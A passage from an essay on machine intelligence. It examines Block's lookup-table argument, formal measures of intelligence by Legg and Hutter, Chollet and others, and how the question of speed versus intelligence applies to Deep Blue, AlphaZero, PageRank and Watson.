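His caution is reasonable about sentience, since nobody has explained why saving memory should produce feeling. The reply is more convincing about intelligence, because concepts and reasoning are ways to answer many questions with limited resources. A program that represents what rain does to gardens can answer thousands of questions about wet weather without storing each answer.

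Still, this is an inference to the best explanation, and other explanations are possible. Block imagines a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. The calculation need not involve an exponential search, yet Block thinks the computer would only be calculating trajectories, not thinking. He concedes that he has not fully argued for this. Someone could reply that the computer's description of the person includes a working brain, so it does contain the concepts, in a very detailed form.

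Newell and Simon described intelligence as a way of preventing problem search from growing exponentially. Daniel Dennett therefore suggested to Block that the definition of intelligence should require a system to produce sensible replies without exponential growth. Block answered that this concedes psychologism, because it makes intelligence depend partly on the internal process. He also asked whether a system must avoid exponential growth altogether or only postpone it. Some version of his lookup table might qualify in a short test if postponing it is enough, but people might fail if a system must avoid it altogether, since their own thinking may use methods that become unmanageable on large problems.

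Block is right that economy is a fact about the process. His dilemma makes it hard to define intelligence exactly, but economy can still count as evidence of intelligence, because evidence can be stronger or weaker.

### A table made from an intelligent program

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott does not accept that Block's machine is unintelligent, though most people who hear about it do. He agrees that nobody could build it. Even if the interrogator's remarks are limited to 500 characters and mostly common words, he estimates that there would be over 10<sup>367</sup> possible remarks at each turn and that the table would have about 10<sup>17,500</sup> branching points. The table would also have to include pauses, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to work out 40,803 ÷ 203 than 347 + 702.

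McDermott objects to Block's account of where the table comes from. If programmers imagined every conversation, the machine would merely play back their thoughts after a delay. He proposes that a computer could make the table from a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and is assumed to be as intelligent as she is.

The conversion works by doing calculations in advance. A program that adds two digits has 100 possible inputs. A computer can replace the instruction "add them" with 100 separate instructions, such as "if the digits are 3 and 4, print 7". The new program gives the same answers without adding.

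The Aunt Bertha program repeatedly reads a remark, computes a reply from its stored information, and updates that information. The converter creates a branch for every possible first remark. Because the remark is known within each branch, the converter can compute and store the reply and the updated information. It repeats this for every possible second remark, and so on, until each branch covers the full hour. The converter can then discard the information and keep only the table of replies, because every reply that depends on the information has already been computed.

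Software engineers use small versions of these steps to make programs run faster, and none of the steps changes the program's replies. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent, and concludes that if the original program has mental states, the table has them too.

The lack of a sharp boundary does not show this. A chess player who has memorised the first ten moves of an opening recalls those and thinks out the rest. If the player memorised more of the game, less of the play would come from thinking, though no single move would mark the change. A half-converted Aunt Bertha would likewise recall her early replies and work out the later ones.

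Another difficulty is that the thinking may take place during the conversion. To fill in the table, the converter has to carry out the original program's calculations to find its reply to every remark. If those calculations amount to thinking, the finished table plays back the results of thinking already done. McDermott himself raises this objection to a table written by programmers. He calls the conversion mindless, but that describes only the rules for rearranging the program, not the calculations the converter has to perform.

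McDermott weakens one common reason for agreeing with Block. People compare the machine to someone who looks up square roots because they don't understand them, but every computer looks up its instructions in memory, whatever program it runs. Block's verdict therefore has to depend on how the machine gets from the remark to the reply. His machine only matches one to the other, so the verdict still seems right.

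Both sides can agree about real machines, since no machine in this universe can be the full table. McDermott mentions a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that the Turing test should also require a program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world.

### Economy as evidence, and the calculator

Efficiency can therefore be evidence of intelligence if it means producing a wide range of correct answers with few resources. More storage weakens this evidence because a device could look up the answers instead of computing them. Levesque wrote in 2009 that a home computer would struggle to store the totals of all pairs of six-digit numbers. That table has 10<sup>12</sup> entries and takes up about three terabytes, so it now fits on one hard disk. A device that adds two six-digit numbers might now be using a table, and a tester who wants to rule this out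 has to set longer sums.

A program's small size is evidence of intelligence only if the program also performs well over a wide range of inputs. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, needed only about 200 lines in one version. It looked for key words, so a remark about being afraid of one's father might produce a question about fathers. People enjoyed talking to it, but anyone who tested it deliberately could soon expose it. Simple tricks like this take up little space, which is a reason to vary the questions when testing a program.

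A search engine can respond to far more queries than a table could list, so it must contain a method for matching and ranking pages. But the answers on those pages, like the good moves of Block's chess player, are evidence of someone else's intelligence.

A pocket calculator has a better claim because it works out answers that nobody wrote down. There are about 10<sup>20</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to store on its chip, so a calculator that can add any pair must contain a method and, by the reasoning above, really does add.

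A 10-by-10 table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying are enough to explain every total a calculator displays, so there is no reason to suppose that the calculator also has concepts or can reason about numbers. Explaining how a compact program could discuss gardens, chess and grief would require much more.

The calculator's efficiency also comes from methods that people discovered. The school method takes about a million digit multiplications to multiply two 1,000-digit numbers. In 1962 Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published a method that needs only tens of thousands, because its work grows as *n*<sup>1.585</sup> instead of *n*<sup>2</sup>, where *n* is the number of digits. Engineers could make a calculator more efficient by building in this method, but mathematicians discovered it.

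*Artificial Addition* imagines a world in which people add by instinct, without knowing how. Their pocket calculators store a giant table of arithmetic facts that experts typed in. If someone discovered carrying, engineers could replace the table with a few circuits. The discoverer would deserve more admiration than the new calculator, which could not have found the rule and could not look for a better one. A machine that worked out carrying from a few hundred examples, and then applied it to longer numbers than those in the examples, would deserve some of the discoverer's credit.

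## Definitions that put a number on intelligence

Several researchers have proposed formulas for measuring how much intelligence to credit to such a machine. These formulas apply to calculators as readily as to people, so they can be used to check whether the common view that calculators are not intelligent follows from a precise definition.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a standard for judging numerical definitions of intelligence from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. An exact definition should agree with the everyday word in most cases, but may depart from it where that helps science, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. A person's 100-metre running time is exact, but it would be a poor definition of intelligence because hardly anybody uses the word that way. The same objection would apply to a formula that rated a pocket calculator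 above a dog.

### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the best-known formula in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed many expert definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

To make this exact, they imagine an agent that takes turns with an environment. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. In each turn, it receives an observation and a numerical reward, then chooses an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when somebody tosses two coins, and it receives a reward of 1 if it is right. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, which is the best any agent can do with fair coins.

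An agent's intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, with more weight on simple environments than on complex ones:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
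- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every environment in E.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. On an intelligence test, 10 is scored as correct because it follows from the simpler rule.

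The weights favour breadth. Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A mediocre learner that earns half the reward in the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores about 0.19, almost 200 times as much.

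For this reason Legg and Hutter rate the chess computer Deep Blue "very low", below an extremely simple learner that records which actions it has tried after each observation and what reward followed. This learner takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It could not play chess, but it would do fairly well in many simple games that Deep Blue cannot play at all.

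They do not rate a calculator, but its score is easy to estimate. In a game that rewards correct sums, it gets the full reward. In other games, it keeps displaying results regardless of the reward it receives, so it succeeds only by luck, such as when the game happens to reward repeating a number. A search engine that only retrieves pages has the same weakness. One that adjusts its ranking to users' clicks is a limited learner, with clicks as its reward.

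An agent can raise its score by remembering more or by looking further ahead. In one of Legg and Hutter's games, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for a reward eight times as large. The simple learner looks only at the next reward, so it stays at the bottom except when it climbs by chance, while an agent that plans two turns ahead climbs every time.

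### The slowest agent comes first

The formula has no term for the time an agent takes. The environment waits for each action, so a faster chip would not change the calculator's score, and an agent would not score lower for taking a billion years over each move.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score. On each turn, it considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, works through all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. A program could approach AIXI's score by exhaustive calculation, but this would take far too long to be practical.

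Other definitions include limits on resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that a definition need not mention limits on computing if those limits are unavoidable, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain.

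The rat is a good reason not to score an agent higher for having a smaller brain when abilities are equal. But a measure that ignores computation cannot distinguish choosing well from trying everything, which was the difference that mattered most to Newell and Simon. It also gives Block's lookup table full credit for whatever the table can do. Legg and Hutter accept this. They "simply do not care" whether an agent is clever or absurdly inefficient, as long as it succeeds widely. They treat intelligence per unit of computing as a separate quantity, and as an important goal for AI research. Learning efficiency does affect the score, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns.

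### Who sets the weights

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which the theory calls the "reference machine". With an unusual language, even a calculator can score close to the maximum. Suppose that in one such language the single digit 0 is a complete program for the game that rewards correct sums, while every other program begins with ten 1s. The adding game then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together weigh at most 1/1,024. A calculator scores at least 0.5, and no agent can score more than 0.501.

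*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) makes the objection more general, arguing that a suitable choice of reference machine can make any software agent optimal. Legg and Hutter had conceded that rankings can change with this choice. They suggested allowing only simple machines, which would probably exclude a language with addition built in, but said nobody had found an elegant solution.

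*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to favor simple ones. Without that preference, little of the definition is left. The "No Free Lunch" theorem implies that no method beats any other when all problems are weighted equally, and critics have used it to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not weight environments equally. Their ranking of agents therefore depends on the assumption that simple environments matter more.

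The definition is also not straightforward to turn into a test. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can approach an agent's score but never finish computing it.

### Efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all. Developers can "buy" any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice data, and the result tells nobody how well the system would cope with something new. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. For a single task, the score is roughly

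skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the courses of training that might lead the system to the required skill, and then over all tasks in a chosen range, weighting each task by how valuable the researcher considers it.

Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that for adding numbers of any length this program has 1,000 bits:

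- The priors are the share of those 1,000 bits that the system has before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training, as a share of the same length. If a slow learner has to see something several times, each useful repetition counts.
- The generalization difficulty is the share that would still be missing if one combined the untrained system with the simplest program that gets the training examples right.

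If a system starts with 100 bits, receives 300 more from experience and faces a generalization difficulty of 0.6, the fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. A second system that reaches the same skill from the same starting point but needs 500 bits of experience gets 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 1.0.

A calculator's designers put in all 1,000 bits. Its priors are 1, its experience is 0, and its generalization difficulty is 0 because nothing is missing. Its score is therefore 0 / 1, or 0. Making the calculator faster or more accurate can improve only the skill term, which is multiplied by zero. Chollet writes only that a system which starts out skilled "would score poorly", since in practice it may have a little left to learn. Deep Blue would score no higher, because its engineers supplied its chess knowledge. Samuel's checkers program would score above zero, because it learned from play how much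 weight to give each feature of the board.

In Chollet's terms, a calculator is a "skill program", the product of an intelligent process in its designers. He thinks people confuse the process with the product because the two always occur together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it.

Chollet also shows why a learner has to do more than fit its examples. Suppose a program is given two examples, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are true, but this gives the wrong answer if −0.1 turns out to be true. A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. Chollet therefore treats simplicity differently from Legg and Hutter, because the shortest rule that fits past examples may discard information needed for future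 ones.

This formula, too, omits time, energy and the amount of computing. Chollet says researchers could add them for particular purposes, but he considers information efficiency the most useful kind of efficiency to measure at present.

### Systems that have stopped learning

Chollet's score of zero is convincing for a calculator, but it seems too low for some other systems, such as a language model that can still explain a proof after its developers have stopped training it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) therefore distinguishes the stock of useful structure a system has already acquired from the flow, which is how much it adds for each unit of energy it uses up. A system that no longer learns has zero flow, but according to the paper this does not mean "zero intelligence". By this account, a calculator has a small stock and no flow.

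*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes a similar view of Chollet. One speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's approach may measure only aptitude for the one kind of abstract puzzle in his test.

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, goes furthest in the other direction by defining intelligence as the ability to produce further examples of a concept from given ones. The score is the largest difference that a chosen set of judges or tests can find between the given examples and the new ones, so a lower score is better. Ng says that a fixed program for calculus problems is extremely intelligent within its field, although it cannot learn, and he allows systems that rely on memorisation to qualify. By this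 reasoning, a pocket calculator is extremely intelligent at arithmetic. Ng accepts that this kind of intelligence is limited to a particular field, so pigeons that learn to sort images of breast tissue almost as well as specialists are intelligent at that task.

An advantage of Ng's definition is that it gives weight to the calculator's perfect record. But it also counts a photocopier as intelligent, because a photocopier produces another example of any page it receives, and Ng himself includes a species that reproduces. By Carnap's standard, this is far from the everyday meaning of "intelligence".

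*Efficiency Theory* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force. Under this definition, discovering how to carry digits in addition shows intelligence, but a calculator's use of that method does not. Yampolskiy adds that an efficient algorithm can itself be said to show intelligence in a narrow domain. In that sense, the calculator would show a little intelligence because of its method, but not because of its speed.

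A few definitions do count speed, but only the speed of learning. *A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's idea to living things. It divides the new competence a system gains by the sum of the data, energy, development and time the gain required, then multiplies the result by how well the system keeps itself going. A quick learner scores higher than a slow one, but a calculator gains no competence, so its score is again zero. The formula also requires a way to convert hours, joules and data into a common unit so they can be added.

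### Scales that compare machines with people

The "Levels of AGI" table by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rates AI systems by comparing their performance with people's. Level 2 requires the performance of a median skilled adult, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Levels 3 and 4 require the 90th and 99th percentiles.

The adapted version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* lists Amazon Mechanical Turk at level 0 too, as an example of "General Non-AI". Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small online jobs for pay, and between them they can do most things that anyone can do at a keyboard. Level 0 therefore cannot mean poor performance. It is a separate category for things that Morris and colleagues do not regard as AI, which helps to explain why the calculator is there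 despite its perfect sums. Their definitions of performance and generality, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes, include no rule for deciding what belongs at level 0.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts speed as 10% of its total score for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten equally weighted abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. The other nine are knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing memories, retrieving them, vision and hearing.

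Arithmetic makes up a fifth of the mathematics score, or 2% of the total. A calculator would not earn all of that, because the tests include word problems, such as how many pens Janet has after buying six bags of nine. Quick sums are also one of ten kinds of speed test, alongside reading speed and reaction time. If the ten kinds count equally, quick sums add 1%, so the calculator would score less than 3% in total. Once it had full marks for quick sums, doing them a million times faster would not raise its score.

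Speed contributed little to recent progress on this scale. In the published results, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but both received 3% for speed. GPT-5's largest gains were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing.

The table below applies four of the definitions to three machines. Legg and Hutter rated Deep Blue themselves, and the "Levels of AGI" entries come from the adapted table. The other entries are estimates.

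| Definition | Pocket calculator | Search engine, retrieval only | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Chollet | Zero or nearly so | Zero or nearly so | Zero or nearly so |
| Levels of AGI | Level 0, narrow | Not listed | Level 4, narrow |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Below 3% | About 10% if finding a page counts as knowing the answer | Close to 0% |

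The search engine would get its 10%, for general knowledge, only if fetching a page about the Congress of Vienna counts as knowing what the Congress's goals were.

### Whether a faster mind is a smarter one

In a 1993 essay on superhuman machines, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related distinction between a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

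Vinge's example of a sped-up dog is a strong argument that speed alone is not enough, but it depends on the abilities a dog lacks. A scientist thinking a thousand times faster could finish the work of an 80-year life in about 29 days. Anyone who judged by results per month would rate that scientist far above all others, although an ordinary person could have had each of the same thoughts.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes three kinds of speedup. If an agent and its environment run faster together, nothing changes for either. If only the agent runs faster, it has longer to think between events and should decide better, though perhaps only up to a point, because the information it can think about is limited. If only the environment runs faster, the agent learns more before each action but has less time to think.

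Hutter adds that people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster, and that two programs might give identical answers at different speeds, so it is doubtful that the faster one is more intelligent. But some programs give better answers the longer they run, so a faster computer lets them make better decisions in the same time. He concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary" between speed and intelligence.

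The boundary is easier to draw for particular machines. A chess program plays better with extra speed because it can examine more moves. A calculator can't improve a correct sum by running for longer. Hutter describes the same limit in noughts and crosses, where a player who never makes a mistake can get faster but not better. Speed makes a system more capable if its method can turn additional steps into better answers. Additional steps can help a person solve a hard problem, but they apparently wouldn't help a dog learn algebra.

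AI developers often measure computing speed and the efficiency of algorithms together. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Legg and Hutter, estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. They multiply these figures and round down to get tenfold yearly growth in what they call effective compute, so a better algorithm counts as if it were more computers. They leave open how much this growth will increase ability. Progress will be slow if each equal step in ability requires ten times the computing, but very fast if ability grows in proportion to computing.

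### One number or several

Each of these scales depends on a decision about which tasks count and how much. Legg and Hutter make that decision when they choose a reference machine, and Chollet makes it when he assigns values to tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues make it when they give ten abilities equal weight, though no formula can show that vision should count exactly as much as reasoning.

A machine can also earn a good total score with a collection of unrelated tricks. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that a machine made of separate programs for common types of IQ question might get a respectable score and be nearly useless for anything else. Human intelligence tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not built this way, which is safe for people but not for computers.

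*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each agent separately on families of ability such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. The score for a family is the agent's worst result in it, and every agent gets the same computing resources. To reach a higher level, an agent has to pass a threshold in every family, so a high score in one cannot make up for failing in another. A calculator would stay at the lowest level, which is for narrow systems that need a person to oversee every step.

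Scales based on human abilities also have an upper limit. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, so the scale cannot give a higher mathematics score for later advances. Genewein and colleagues mention that by 2026 OpenAI had used AI to construct a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

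Helen Keller would also have lost at least 20% on the same scale because she could not see or hear. The scale defines general AI and is not a test for people, but her example shows that a machine could lose many marks for what it cannot see or hear without reasoning any worse.

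## Machines that won by speed and scale

Researchers can use a formula to rate a machine by how it would perform on thousands of tasks, but most arguments about machine intelligence have concerned machines famous for doing one thing well. Newell and Simon regarded every new program as an experiment that its builders run and inspect to learn whether the method works. A program that wins at chess by examining millions of positions shows that chess can be won that way, but it doesn't prove that people play like this or that the program could do anything else.

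Newell and Simon also thought that narrow tasks hide what intelligence contributes, because designers can foresee nearly everything that might happen and prepare for it. They measured a system's intelligence by how well it reaches its goals despite "variations, difficulties and complexities".

### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human rate at 2 a second. At those rates, a person would examine 360 positions in three minutes and Deep Blue would examine 36 billion, yet the match was close.

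To choose a move, the program examined its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line and assumed that each side would play its best moves. Suppose move A gives a score of +1 against the opponent's best reply. The program then turns to move B and finds that one reply lowers the score to −2. It can drop B without examining the other replies, because B is already worse than A. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the best score the search finds.

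Pruning can greatly shorten the search. If every position offers 35 moves, there are about 1.8 billion ways to play the next six moves, three for each side. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, pruning reduces that number to about 86,000. Real programs order their moves less well and so prune less, but even the best-known example of brute force relied partly on avoiding unnecessary search.

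Deep Blue's builders, with help from grandmasters, chose about 8,000 features of a position, such as the safety of the king, and decided or tuned how much each should count toward the position's score. Deep Blue did not study its opponent during play. The 1997 discussion *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* quotes Murray Campbell of IBM as saying that "there is no psychology at work" in the program.

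Kasparov changed his mind about Deep Blue's intelligence. After losing a game to an earlier version in 1996, he wrote in *Time* that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence". The machine had given up a pawn, apparently on judgement, and he learned only afterwards that it had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back. In the *New York Review of Books* in 2010, he wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a "programmable alarm clock" is, and gave the credit to IBM's team. The analogy goes too far, since an alarm clock never compares alternatives. But his change of mind fits Turing's remark that people see less intelligence in a thing once they can explain it.

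IBM didn't claim that the machine was intelligent either. Korf (1997) reports in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that the company's website answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Korf points out that researchers developed pruning and position scoring in the 1950s as part of AI. IBM instead credited "expert systems", citing the machine's list of opening moves, which Korf calls a rote table. He suspects that the company was avoiding a label with a bad reputation, so its answer is weak evidence about how the machine worked.

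McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, rejects many commentators' argument that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it only searched "blindly". Any real explanation of intelligence, he writes, must break it down into steps that are not intelligent, and a single brain cell is as blind as a chess chip. Grandmasters also cannot report everything their brains do. If much of their skill consists of comparing a position with 10,000 others they have studied, the right one "just occurs to them" and looks like insight, while a computer doing the same would leave a record of 10,000 laborious comparisons.

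McDermott adds that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. After Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov, he said in a *New York Times* article that he used to think chess required thought but now saw that it didn't. He said a player can bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

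McDermott and Hofstadter accepted the same facts about Deep Blue but disagreed about whether it was thinking. McDermott held that it thinks about chess in the same sense that an aeroplane flies, since flying is travelling through the air by any method. For Hofstadter, thinking is one method of playing chess, and Deep Blue had found another. No chess result could settle this disagreement, but the 1996 game had already undermined the older belief that only a deep thinker could play at that level, and Hofstadter abandoned that belief.

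McDermott still called Deep Blue unintelligent, or at most "a little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. This objection doesn't depend on how Deep Blue chose its moves.

More calculation did not always win, even after 1997. Kasparov describes an online tournament in 2005 in which people could team up with computers. A strong human player with a fairly weak laptop beat Hydra, a specialised chess computer like Deep Blue. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament. They beat grandmasters who had more powerful machines because they were better at directing their computers to the positions worth examining.

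### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and learned which positions were worth examining. Its main component was a neural network that took in a position and produced two outputs. The first was a probability for each legal move, used as an initial guess at which moves to examine. The second was an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

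Before moving, the program played out many continuations. It favoured moves that the network rated as likely, that had led to good positions so far, and that it had not yet examined much. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the network on the program's games against itself. A loss counted as −1, so if the network had rated a position at 0.2 and the program went on to lose, the error was the square of 1.2, or 1.44. Training adjusted the network to make such errors smaller. If the network had given a move a probability of 10% and 60% of the continuations in the search then began with that move, training raised the 10%. As the network gradually got better at predicting what a search would find, later searches became more selective.

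In that first study, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, and Stockfish, the champion program it beat, examined 70 million. In the full evaluation, AlphaZero examined 60,000 a second and Stockfish roughly 60 million (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*).

| Chess player | Positions per second | Where its judgement of positions came from |
|---|---|---|
| Human champion | About 2 | Study and play |
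| AlphaZero (2018) | 60,000 | Games against itself |
| Stockfish (2016 version) | About 60 million | Features and weights chosen largely by people |
| Deep Blue (1997) | About 200 million | Features and weights chosen largely by people |

AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish allowed one minute per move and gave Stockfish little memory, which critics said handicapped it. In 2018 each side had three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the kind of hardware used in its own championship. AlphaZero still won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, which answers most of the criticism.

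AlphaZero may have spent billions of operations on each position, so searching a thousand times fewer positions did not necessarily mean doing a thousand times less computing. It ran on four chips built for neural networks, which together could perform hundreds of trillions of simple operations a second. Its search was economical, and it used its speed to judge positions well instead of judging more of them.

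AlphaZero was an inefficient learner. A talented child reaches a good standard at chess after a few thousand games. According to Kasparov's *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (2018), AlphaZero played more games in a few hours than have been recorded in the whole history of chess. Its chess training took about nine hours, with 5,000 chips generating games.

Kasparov, who had compared Deep Blue to an alarm clock, credited this machine with "superior understanding" and wrote that it worked "smarter, not harder". He also admitted he was pleased that its style resembled his own, so he was not an impartial judge. The Go champion Lee Sedol had at first taken AlphaGo, an earlier program that beat him in 2016, for a machine that calculated probabilities, but one surprising move convinced him that it was creative.

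*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. The same algorithm mastered chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play shogi. Each finished player was therefore about as narrow as Deep Blue, even though the training method was general.

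### How a search engine finds a page

Search engines work with more data than any chess program needs. Google says its index covers hundreds of billions of pages and takes up more than 100 million gigabytes. No computer could read all of that between a question and its reply, so the search engine does most of the processing beforehand.

Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and collect the text. Other programs then build an index like the one at the back of a book, which lists the pages that contain each word. Suppose "lawn" occurs on pages 3, 8 and 12, and "weeds" on pages 8, 12 and 40. When someone searches for both words, the search engine only has to compare two short lists to find pages 8 and 12.

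Matching words was not enough to search the web well. In 1998, Google's founders, Brin and Page, described their prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They reported that in November 1997 only one of the four leading commercial search engines returned its own page when someone searched for its name. Very short pages also matched short queries too well, so a search for "Bill Clinton" on one major engine returned a page with only a picture and a three-word insult.

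Brin and Page therefore also ranked pages by the links between them. Their formula, PageRank, gives page A the score

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T<sub>1</sub>)/C(T<sub>1</sub>) + ... + PR(T<sub>n</sub>)/C(T<sub>n</sub>))

- T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>n</sub> are the pages that link to A.
- C(T<sub>1</sub>) is the number of links that leave page T<sub>1</sub>, so a page divides its influence among all the pages it links to.
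- d is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.85.

In a web of three pages, suppose X links to Y and Z, Y links only to Z, and Z links only to X. The scores depend on each other, so the computer gives every page a starting score of 1 and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle, at about 1.16 for X, 0.64 for Y and 1.19 for Z. X and Y have one incoming link each, but X scores much higher because its link comes from Z, which has the highest score and links only to X. Brin and Page explain a page's score as the chance that a bored surfer, who clicks links at random and sometimes starts again on a random page, will be looking at that page.

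PageRank could rank 26 million pages in a few hours on an ordinary workstation of the time, but it got its information from people. A link on the early web usually meant that somebody thought a page was worth visiting. PageRank added up those opinions, much as Deep Blue added up features that grandmasters thought important.

Google also indexed the words of a link under the page the link pointed to. This let the engine find pictures and other items that contain no text, but it could also return a page it had never visited, or even one that had never existed. A librarian who recommended a nonexistent book would seem to be lying or confused, but the engine was only matching words to an address.

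A search engine returns a list of ten pages rather than an answer of its own. Two of the pages may contradict each other, and the reader has to decide which to trust and whether they settle the question.

### Watson and the crocodile

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of puns and indirect hints. Watson had to give a single answer to each clue it attempted. It was not connected to the internet and relied on a large store of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts.

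Watson first analysed the clue to work out what kind of answer it needed, such as a city or a person. It then ran many searches through its texts, collected possible answers and scored them with more than a hundred techniques. One technique might check whether a candidate was the right kind of thing, and another whether the dates fitted. Watson had learned from old quiz questions how much weight to give each score, and it pressed the buzzer only when its combined confidence was high enough. Project leader David Ferrucci and his colleagues reported in 2010 that a single processor needed about two hours to answer one question. Thousands of processors working together cut that to a few seconds, which Watson needed to compete in a quiz.

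Watson made a famous mistake in the category US cities. The clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson said Toronto, with very low confidence. A human contestant would have ruled out any city outside the United States, but Watson treated the category as a piece of evidence that other evidence could outweigh.

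Searle responded in the *Wall Street Journal* that Watson did not understand the questions or its answers, and did not know that it was playing a game or that it had won. He had argued similarly with the Chinese room. But he would have said the same of a program that never confused Toronto with Chicago, so his argument does not help distinguish a weak question-answerer from a good one.

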